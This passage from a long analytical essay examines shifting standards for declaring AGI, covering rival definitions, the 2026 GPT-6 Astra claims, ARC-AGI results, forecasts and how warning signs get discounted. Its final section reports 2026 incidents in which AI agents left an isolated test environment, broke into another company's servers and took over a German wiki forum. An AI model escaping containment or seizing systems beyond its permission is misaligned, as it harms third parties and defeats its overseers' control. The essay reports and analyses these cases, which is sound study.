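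The prediction test checks whether meeting the standard goes with doing well on other tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) questions the common assumption that a fixed set of tasks can reliably represent intelligence. Suppose two models both score 90 on an old test, but one scores 40 and the other 70 on a new test. If the second model also does better on jobs that neither test contains, the new test measures a real difference. If the two do equally well on those jobs, the new test may only be harder. A lowered standard can also fail the prediction test, if machines that meet it do badly at the work it was supposed to represent.

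The five professions give mixed results.

- In chess, most critics decided only after machines began winning that the game did not require thought, and few of them said the same of Kasparov, but they were right that Deep Blue's victories did not predict ability at anything else.
- In translation, researchers began to compare whole articles only after Microsoft's claim, but they judged human and machine versions alike and found errors that ordinary readers would meet.
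- Radiologists performed biopsies and consulted colleagues long before AI arrived, so their broader account of the job passes on timing and even-handedness, but it predicts whether hospitals will need them and not how accurately software reads a scan.
- In programming, maintainers already asked human contributors for code they would accept, and their rejection of many AI changes that had passed automatic tests shows that this standard measures something those tests missed, although FrontierCode still lacks human scores for comparison.
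- In mathematics, Thurston praised understanding long before machines could prove hard theorems, but the profession went on rewarding people for theorems, and it is unclear whether machines that explain proofs well will also be better at finding new mathematics.

The same tests of timing and prediction apply to people who set the standard too low. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists passes the timing test because he gave it before software could read scans as well as they did. It fails the prediction test because software that reads scans well can't necessarily do the rest of a radiologist's job.

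### The objection that all standards are social

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that a standard can be an error even though people invent every standard. The article discusses definitions of AGI, which both describe a system and express approval of it, so more evidence about machines may never settle which definition is right. It therefore examines how well each definition does what people want it to do.

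Aguilera Briones argues that a public standard should make its hidden choices explicit. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. Every candidate should be judged by the same documented procedure. People should also ask who wrote the standard, who profits from it, who certifies the results and who may revise it. A definition from a company that benefits from a particular verdict may be correct, but it is suspect as a public standard, like a safety rule written by the firm it regulates.

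This procedure isn't neutral either. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that its criteria reflect a view of what public decisions require, and that one person selected and scored all the definitions in the demonstration. But the procedure narrows the dispute, because once people have stated what a standard is for, it is partly a factual question whether the standard suits that purpose and whether a machine meets it. IBM's customers chose to care about speed, but their opinion did not affect whether a FORTRAN program ran as fast as a hand-written one.

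When people disagree about the purpose itself, evidence alone won't decide between their standards. Some mathematicians want proofs mainly to establish what is true, while others want them mainly for understanding. Both groups can still agree on whether a proof serves each purpose, as with the Riemann proof.

### The objection that a machine can pass without the ability

A machine may pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. For example, some models had seen answers from SWE-bench Verified in training. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, give the general form of the objection to treating a pass as proof of ability, using a distinction that Zenon Pylyshyn drew four decades ago. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do so by the same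 method on the same basic architecture.

One example is Centaur, a language model that researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's behaviour on tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still matches people's usual choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use what the instructions mean. The original scores alone don't show this.

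Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's strong equivalence too demanding, because a computer need not work like a brain. They propose an intermediate standard based on seven features of the problem-solving process, including making and revising attempts, coping with uncertainty and deciding which problems are worthwhile. In their view, current AI agents have some of these features, only appear to have others, and do not frame the problems they solve.

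This standard is even-handed, because Richardson and colleagues intend it for people, machines and even honeybee swarms. Its result on timing is mixed, since the distinction is old but the seven features are a recent proposal. It is weakest on prediction. Richardson and colleagues propose audits that would rate people and machines on the same tasks, but a system that lacks some of the features might still do new work well. The game-designing AI had no chance to test or revise its ideas, and buyers still preferred its games. How a system works matters much more to someone deciding whether to trust it with unfamiliar problems than to someone who only wants a good game.

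A test that is sound for people may be unsound for machines, because abilities that usually go together in people may not go together in a machine. A hard proof was a better sign of understanding when only people could find one. An examiner can assume that a human programmer has not memorised the answers to hundreds of obscure bugs, but cannot assume this of a machine. Even-handedness therefore means requiring the same ability of both, which sometimes takes different tests. Critics who suspect that a machine has passed without the ability should say which altered or unfamiliar task it would fail, and accept the result if it succeeds.

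## Verdicts on whether AGI has arrived

In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia said that AGI was here, and several researchers replied that it was not. Both sides were judging OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and few people disputed its test results. The two sides disagreed about what a machine has to do to count as AGI.

The term AGI came out of an earlier argument about what should count as AI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) recounts that by about 2000 people were applying "artificial intelligence" to chess programs, spam filters and the talking guides in shopping centres. In 2001 some researchers wanted to return to the field's original goal of building a machine with the full range of human intelligence, and they needed a title for a book about it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Some years later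 the group learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology. The label "artificial intelligence" had spread to almost anything that worked, whereas the AI effect predicts that a label will apply to less as machines succeed. The researchers adopted a new label without specifying a test for it.

### Five definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. She also objected that the definition ranks productivity above care, responsibility and ethical judgement.

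If "most" refers to money, a machine can stop meeting the charter's standard because firms adopt it. Suppose employers pay £60 million a year for work that a machine does better than people, and £40 million for work that it does worse. The machine then outperforms people at most of the valuable work. Once firms use it, spending on the first kind of work may fall to £10 million. That is only a fifth of the new total, so the machine would no longer meet the standard, even though its abilities haven't changed.

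*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale for rating AI systems by performance and generality. Performance ranges from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman". Generality is whether the system reaches that level on one narrow task or across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI and thought competent AGI came closest to what people had usually meant by "AGI".

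François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much practice it gets. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

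*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten equally weighted abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which has shaped most major individual intelligence tests since the late 1990s. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The definition produces a score that anyone can track, but the equal weights are arbitrary, since speed counts for as much as mathematics.

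Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that machines had already met the standard for AGI. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, holds that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like mind or superhuman ability. No individual person meets these demands, and nobody calls a physicist unintelligent for speaking only one language. The main attraction of this view is that people and machines are held to the same standard. But the models of early 2026 already qualified by that standard, so it cannot distinguish them from Astra and is little help in explaining what changed in September.

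### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

A new podcast released a long interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 September, according to Sources' *Trailer*. Information Age reports that in the interview he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring its arrival would have no significance.

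Two days later OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman also conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied, according to Huxiu, that the word no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, tied to the company's mission. He had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross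 most people's AGI threshold".

On Sunday 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, having deleted an earlier post that said 300,000 (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

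Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a research association, confirmed the complaint about definitions. It found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

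Other experts also disagreed with the announcements, for reasons of varying strength. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would eat his hat if there were not "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This prediction is testable, but Walsh did not name any such thing. Johnson did not believe Astra was AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by, but without a definition it is equally hard to be confident that Astra is not AGI. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had spent three hours supervising GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, as it moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, so his experience is weak evidence about Astra.

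Huxiu argues that the dispute over whether AGI has arrived proves that it has not, because a true AGI would end the argument. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov is a counterexample, since nobody doubted that the machine had won, yet people argued for years about what the win meant.

### ARC-AGI from the first version to the third

Astra's most discussed result came from ARC-AGI, the series of tests that Chollet began in 2019. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The second version, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules.

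The third replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, dates its release to March 2026. Buntz (2026), in Research & Development World, reports that every leading model then scored below 1 per cent. People could solve all the games.

The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* for the first model and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* for the others.

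| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 72.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The last column mixes two ways of running the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. Astra scored 62.7 per cent that way and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions. intenex, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes an estimate that the same change would have lifted GPT-5.6 Sol from 7.8 to about 30 per cent. According to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), Nvidia had reported a perfect score on the 25 public games in August, using software it had built around a model.

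The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should solve the games under those standard conditions, and Astra fell more than a third short of that.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it, which is demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, the foundation had predicted that this kind of efficiency would continue to separate people from machines. It now says that Astra has surpassed people on this measure. However, the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, enough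 to pay people for more than a thousand attempts at a game.

ARC Prize called the result a milestone worth celebrating but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said in March, before any model came close, that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus (2026) made the same point on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and added that the model looked like a genuine advance.

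### ARC Prize's stopping rule

By the rule mentioned earlier, ARC Prize will stop replacing its test and accept that AGI has arrived once nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The replacements so far have been reasonable. The old scores stand, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.5 per cent on the first version but 1.5 per cent on the third, so the third clearly measured something the first had missed.

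The rule is hard to apply because a failure to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines may only show that people have not looked hard enough. Suppose test-makers write 1,000 puzzles that nearly everyone can solve, and a machine fails three of them. Under a literal reading of the rule, AGI has not arrived, even if the machine can do most people's jobs. Puzzles that are easy for the machine and hard for people do not count. People who follow the rule could therefore recognize AGI years too late. A workable version would specify who searches, for how long, and how many of the machine's failures they will tolerate.

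A machine could also satisfy the rule before it meets ARC Prize's own definition of AGI, which includes any skill a human can acquire. The rule covers only tasks that people find easy, and surgery takes a person years to learn, so a machine that could never learn surgery might still satisfy the rule.

ARC Prize's next test may abandon the rule that tasks should be easy for ordinary people. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, noted at Astra's launch that a fourth version was still to come. ARC Prize says it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). Few people can do either. A fourth version built on them might be very useful, but a machine could fail it and still do everything ordinary people find easy. ARC Prize would then need to publish a new end point before models attempt the test.

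### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus had written down his own requirements in advance. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would manage at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, staking $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000. Judges whom both accept will decide the outcome. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

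They set four tasks at the level of ordinary adults, two at that of experts and four at that of the most capable people alive. The list includes following the plot of a new film and laughing at the right moments, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The top four tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

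Someone who completed all the ordinary and expert tasks would score six, so a score of eight requires at least two tasks from the top group, which hardly anyone could do. Marcus and Brundage used the list as a test that would be convincing if a machine passed, and it works for that purpose, but it is a poor definition of AGI because a machine could fail it and still be as capable as almost everyone. Roytburg's article blurred this distinction by presenting an Oscar-calibre screenplay as something a well-educated adult can write.

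On launch day Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. Astra's quick learning on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that it could do the video-game task, though those games are turn-based and far simpler than most commercial ones. The Riemann hypothesis has since been proved, but the bet requires discoveries with "little or no human involvement", and a mathematician worked on that proof with Claude.

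### One model against eight standards

The table compares Astra, as it stood in September 2026, with the five definitions and three others from the dispute. Most of the verdicts are estimates, because nobody has published a complete assessment of Astra against them.

| Standard | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, with no comparison against workers across the economy | Not shown |
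| DeepMind's "competent" level | 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, with uneven results elsewhere | Arguably met |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Learned new games in fewer actions than people, with other skills untested | Partly shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Learning that does not outlast the session | Not met |
| Chen and colleagues | Earlier models had already qualified | Met |
| Marcus and Brundage | No known success on any task | Not met |
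| Forrester's first stage | Wrote its own tools and learned within a session | Barely met |
| Huang's definition of March 2026 | No billion-dollar company yet | Not shown |

The verdict in the fourth row depends on memory. Astra can keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and search earlier ones, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat such aids as workarounds for a missing ability. Even if Astra were perfect at the other nine abilities, it would score only 90 per cent.

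The required success rate can also change a verdict. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. The charter sets no required success rate, so two people could apply it to the same measurements and reach different verdicts.

It also matters whether the verdict concerns one model or all of a company's systems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a stronger internal model, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what several systems did together.

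### Raising the bar and lowering it

Forrester, a consultancy, accuses independent experts of moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. It says that Marcus helped to write the 2025 definition and then "shifted" to the ten tasks, but his bet on those tasks came ten months before the definition. Forrester is right that several of the tasks are far above the human average, and Marcus pointed to them when he challenged OpenAI's claims.

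Forrester's standard has the opposite fault. Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, so it can't have fitted them to Astra. But it counts a system as first-stage AGI if it works within a specific domain under close supervision, which gives up most of what "general" meant. Forrester also admits that Astra barely meets two of its three criteria and is weak on the third, collaboration. Its announcement also offers clients a guidance session.

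Huang's standard has changed more. In March 2026, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a company worth $1 billion (Fortune, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). TechSpot reports that he called the milestone senseless during Nvidia's latest earnings call. Days later he again announced that AGI had been achieved, for the third time by Roytburg's count, and did not mention the billion-dollar company.

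Altman has mostly played down the importance of AGI rather than lowered the bar for it. In 2023 OpenAI said AGI could "elevate humanity". By late 2024, Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* reports, Altman expected it to arrive sooner than most people thought and to "matter much less". In January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he called it "a very sloppy term" and hoped OpenAI's scale of five levels would replace the yes-or-no question. Windows Central quotes a later interview in which he said of AGI that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter had defined it in 2018. He may sincerely think progress is too gradual for a single date to mean much, and the table above gives that view some support. But OpenAI has made promises about AGI, so it also benefits if people stop asking whether AGI has arrived.

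The people who declare AGI early usually have something to sell. Nvidia sells the chips, and Huang's post promised 400,000 more. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $852 billion, and Walsh told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The term seems to have had little effect on investors. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent, while those of CoreWeave, which is more exposed to OpenAI, rose 15 per cent. One analyst attributed CoreWeave's rise to the quality of Astra, which had put OpenAI back in the lead.

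Sceptics have interests too. Marcus's reputation rests partly on doubting generative AI, and ARC Prize would have less to do if no gap between people and machines remained, but both praised Astra on the day it appeared. Marcus, Forrester and ARC Prize had also written down their standards beforehand, whereas Brockman and Huang named none.

### How wording changes forecasts

Forecasts of AGI depend on the definition as much as verdicts do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50 per cent chance that they would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116.

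This 69-year gap is hard to justify, because an occupation consists largely of tasks. Slow adoption should not explain it, since the question about occupations was also about what machines could do. Perhaps "task" suggests something short and well defined, like a coding problem, while "occupation" suggests a whole person at work. Radiologists made a similar distinction when they told Hinton that reading scans was only part of their job. In 2022 the two dates were 2060 and 2164, so by 2023 both forecasts had moved earlier and the gap had narrowed from 104 years. Researchers would probably give much earlier dates now.

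In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) a more precise question. It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed this would happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. That assumption makes the dates earlier because it excludes later ones, but the panel also answered months before Astra's release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

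In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026, its staff and American adults largely agreed on what AI could already do but differed on what it would be able to do by 2030. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Staff see unreleased models and know the pace of the work, which is a reason to take their forecast seriously. But they also chose to work at an AI company, and those who responded may be more optimistic than those who did not.

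Economic forecasts are much more modest. Halperin helped run a survey of groups ranging from ordinary people to AI researchers, and told Roytburg that most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. He sees the same caution in financial markets. By his rule of thumb, each extra point of expected growth should raise real interest rates by about a point, so expected growth of 10 per cent would mean real rates near 10 per cent. Real rates have risen three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release barely moved them. These forecasts don't settle whether AGI has arrived, because someone who accepts Chen and colleagues' definition can believe that AGI existed before Astra and still expect only half a point of extra growth.

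## Warning signs that are discounted once they occur

People can disagree about whether a warning sign has occurred, as they do about AGI, because the standard may have moved. A sign usually loses its force in stages. Someone names an event as alarming long before any machine can cause it. The event happens, specialists work out how, and their explanation makes it look ordinary. People then treat it as one more engineering feat or accident and wait for a different sign.

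The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes warning shots from fire alarms. A warning shot is an event that is alarming in itself, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A fire alarm is a milestone that people widely agree means AGI is close. Some people have regarded chess, Go, creating art and passing a Turing test as fire alarms, but there was never wide agreement on any of them, and most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent when machines passed them.

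### The fire alarm argument

The comparison with fire alarms comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke poured into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75 per cent responded to the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when they sat with two actors pretending not to care. Five of eight groups of three ordinary students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

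Yudkowsky argues that people in a group discount signs of danger because nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to seem calm while checking how the others react. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false, but people can leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but none that worked like an alarm, because people could dispute any sign short of AGI itself.

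Part of his case was historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first self-sustaining chain reaction. He argued that if leading experts could not recognise the signs, other people had little chance of doing so.

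Yudkowsky also examined what AI researchers said would convince them that AGI was near. One condition was that their own work would stop feeling difficult. He replied that frontier researchers are paid to do whatever is still difficult, so this condition could not warn anyone in time. At a conference where several prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that most of the confident claims that AGI was distant did not come from a worked-out model of progress.

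Experts have continued to disagree, as he predicted. He was too optimistic in making an exception for a working AGI, since experts disputed even September's announcements that one existed. The smoke experiment is a less reliable guide to what governments will do, because the students were in a room together for a few minutes, while legislators have months and can act on a sign that experts dispute. A reader commented on the essay that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If so, people might also learn to act on a fairly arbitrary sign if they had decided on the response beforehand.

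### Sending the news back twenty years

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues thought an AI takeover wildly implausible and expected plenty of warning. They said they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, or once AI solved famous mathematical problems. Both had happened by September 2026. Aaronson calls it a "shell game" when people name a new sign each time the old one occurs. To keep the standard from moving, he proposes imagining the past few weeks' news sent back twenty years and asking whether it would have looked like the start of a singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology. He answers "yes, absolutely", and admits that Yudkowsky was right about the importance of AI and he was wrong.

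The test is a good check on the AI effect because it keeps the standard fixed. But Aaronson listed the warning signs people had in mind in 2006 from memory, after those signs had occurred, and his list matches the events of 2026 suspiciously well. A list written in 2006 would be stronger evidence of what people expected.

The test also involves sending news to the past without anything people have learned since. If Douglas Hofstadter had been told in 1979 that Deep Blue would win its 1997 match, he would have wrongly concluded, given his beliefs about chess at the time, that a machine with general intelligence would exist by 1997. A positive answer to Aaronson's question shows that events have gone far beyond old expectations. This is a good reason to re-examine one's views, but it does not show how dangerous the events are.

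### Signs that were badly chosen

Some people respond to lists like Aaronson's by saying that the old warning signs were badly chosen. Solving a mathematical problem shows ability, but a program could prove theorems indefinitely without harming anyone. An agent that leaves its test environment, however, has crossed a limit that people set. Aaronson's list includes both kinds of sign, and the objection is much stronger against the mathematical results than against the escapes.

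Yudkowsky had accepted a version of this reply in 2017. He argued that the first impressive feats AI achieves will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Suppose experts list ten feats they think require general intelligence, but three of them can be done by some shortcut. Machines will probably achieve those three first. The first three signs will then be false alarms, even though the list was 70 per cent right, and anyone who expects the pattern to continue will dismiss the fourth sign too.

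Whether a machine's success should be discounted depends on how the machine achieved it. Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue's victory mostly showed that chess was easier than people had supposed. He took AlphaGo more seriously because its designers had applied fairly general methods to Go. This is a sound reason for discounting one event and not another, because the evidence could have supported the opposite judgment.

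A well-chosen sign also has to come early enough. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a sceptic about imminent AGI, proposed "canaries" whose collapse would show it was time to worry. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people should worry much sooner if AGI might follow soon after the canaries collapsed. The need for an early sign conflicts with the need for a clear one, because the clearest signs of danger tend to leave the least time to respond.

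### Challenger and the acceptance of risk

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after take-off, killing its crew of seven. Social scientists at first blamed groupthink, the pressure to agree within a close group, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the case for about nine years and instead attributed the disaster to what she called the normalization of deviance.

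The rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, called O-rings, had caused trouble on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers found the cause each time and fixed it, for instance by adding heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Engineers warned about the cold before Challenger's last launch but had too little data to persuade the managers. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how "a no-go below 53°F" (about 12°C) softened into a remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

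According to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), Vaughan also blamed knowledge staying within separate parts of the organisation and a culture in which people minimised or explained away unwelcome test results. The publisher's description of Vaughan's book, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*, calls the launch a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. This is the most useful part of the comparison with AI, because a series of honest explanations and sensible repairs can weaken a warning without anyone lying.

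The comparison has other weaknesses. NASA's engineers were judging the same kind of joint from one flight to the next, so a safe return was some evidence about the next launch. AI companies replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so a past without disasters is less reassuring. NASA's acceptance of the risk also developed inside the organisation, whereas journalists and legislators argued over the AI incidents of 2026 within days of learning about them. Challenger became a famous case because it exploded. Researchers rarely spend nine years studying organisations that relaxed a cautious rule and had no accident, so Vaughan's work explains how people come to accept a risk but not how often this ends in disaster.

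### Fisheries and shifting baselines

In a 1995 article, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described another way of losing a standard, which he called "shifting baselines". He argued that each generation judges later change against the world it first encountered. Fish stocks can therefore decline for a century while each generation of biologists sees only a modest loss.

*The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries* (Pauly, 2016) illustrates the idea with photographs of anglers posing with their trophy fish at Key West, Florida. The fish are smaller in the 1980s than in 1956, and smaller again in 2007, but Pauly remarks that the anglers are "still happy and proud". The photographs are dated records that anyone can compare, although they are not a survey of fish stocks. Official statistics can be less trustworthy. Pauly notes that world catches had been declining since the late 1980s, but over-reporting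 from China hid this for years.

Something similar happens in AI. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, observes in his newsletter *Import AI* that computers identifying objects in images once seemed remarkable, and that computers extending human knowledge is now "rapidly going from remarkable to unremarkable". Someone who joined the field last year may never have found either remarkable. The Chinese statistics also have a parallel in AI, because outsiders learn about most incidents inside AI companies only when the companies report them.

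But Pauly's theory depends on people forgetting earlier conditions or never knowing them, and AI has changed too fast for that. Aaronson could compare 2026 with 2006 because he remembered both. Many of those who now dismiss a sign once endorsed it, so they have either changed their minds or forgotten quickly. The students who changed which dots they called blue are a closer comparison, because their standard drifted within a single session. Getting used to a change is also not always a mistake. A decline in fish is a loss whatever baseline people use, but people were right to stop being astonished by software that recognises a cat.

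### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a test of their hacking ability, AI models had left a "highly isolated" environment and broken into another company's servers. It called the episode "unprecedented". Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported the first reactions in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*. Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky about the danger of superhuman AI, described it as a "warning shot" and wanted global collaboration to stop making models smarter. Other experts saw it as the trial and error of cybersecurity work and no cause for panic. Some pointed out that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so the outcome should not have been very surprising. John Thickstun of Cornell University said that the models' skills would also help defenders, and that stories about dangerous models help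 OpenAI raise money.

In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI classed the case as a "misalignment" (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*). It then began publishing incidents under a new framework, with a first batch (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and another in October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical", yet had taken months to discover or disclose them. By October it had published nineteen cases, most from May or June.

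Public bodies were also divided. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose own tests had produced one of the incidents, called it "unsanctioned agent behaviour". In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large providers to be able to shut a model down. Lieu said the model in the July incident had "gone rogue". But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress soon afterwards, reporters asked whether the incident had come up and he answered "not really".

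Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, attribute much of the disagreement to a split between AI safety researchers and security practitioners. The researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, in which agents pursued aims their makers did not intend, while the practitioners mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the incidents mainly a security problem, and say that known methods would have prevented the July break-in. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would use such methods, and that they underestimated how quickly AI's hacking ability would improve. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they call for urgent work on controlling agents.

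So people can put an event in a less dramatic category without dismissing it. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it personifies software, but takes the incidents seriously and reports researchers' calls for a slowdown. People who find such incidents alarming may also disagree about policy. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave protection against rogue agents as a reason to keep training smarter models, though he warned against using it as an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026).

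### Explained events and common events

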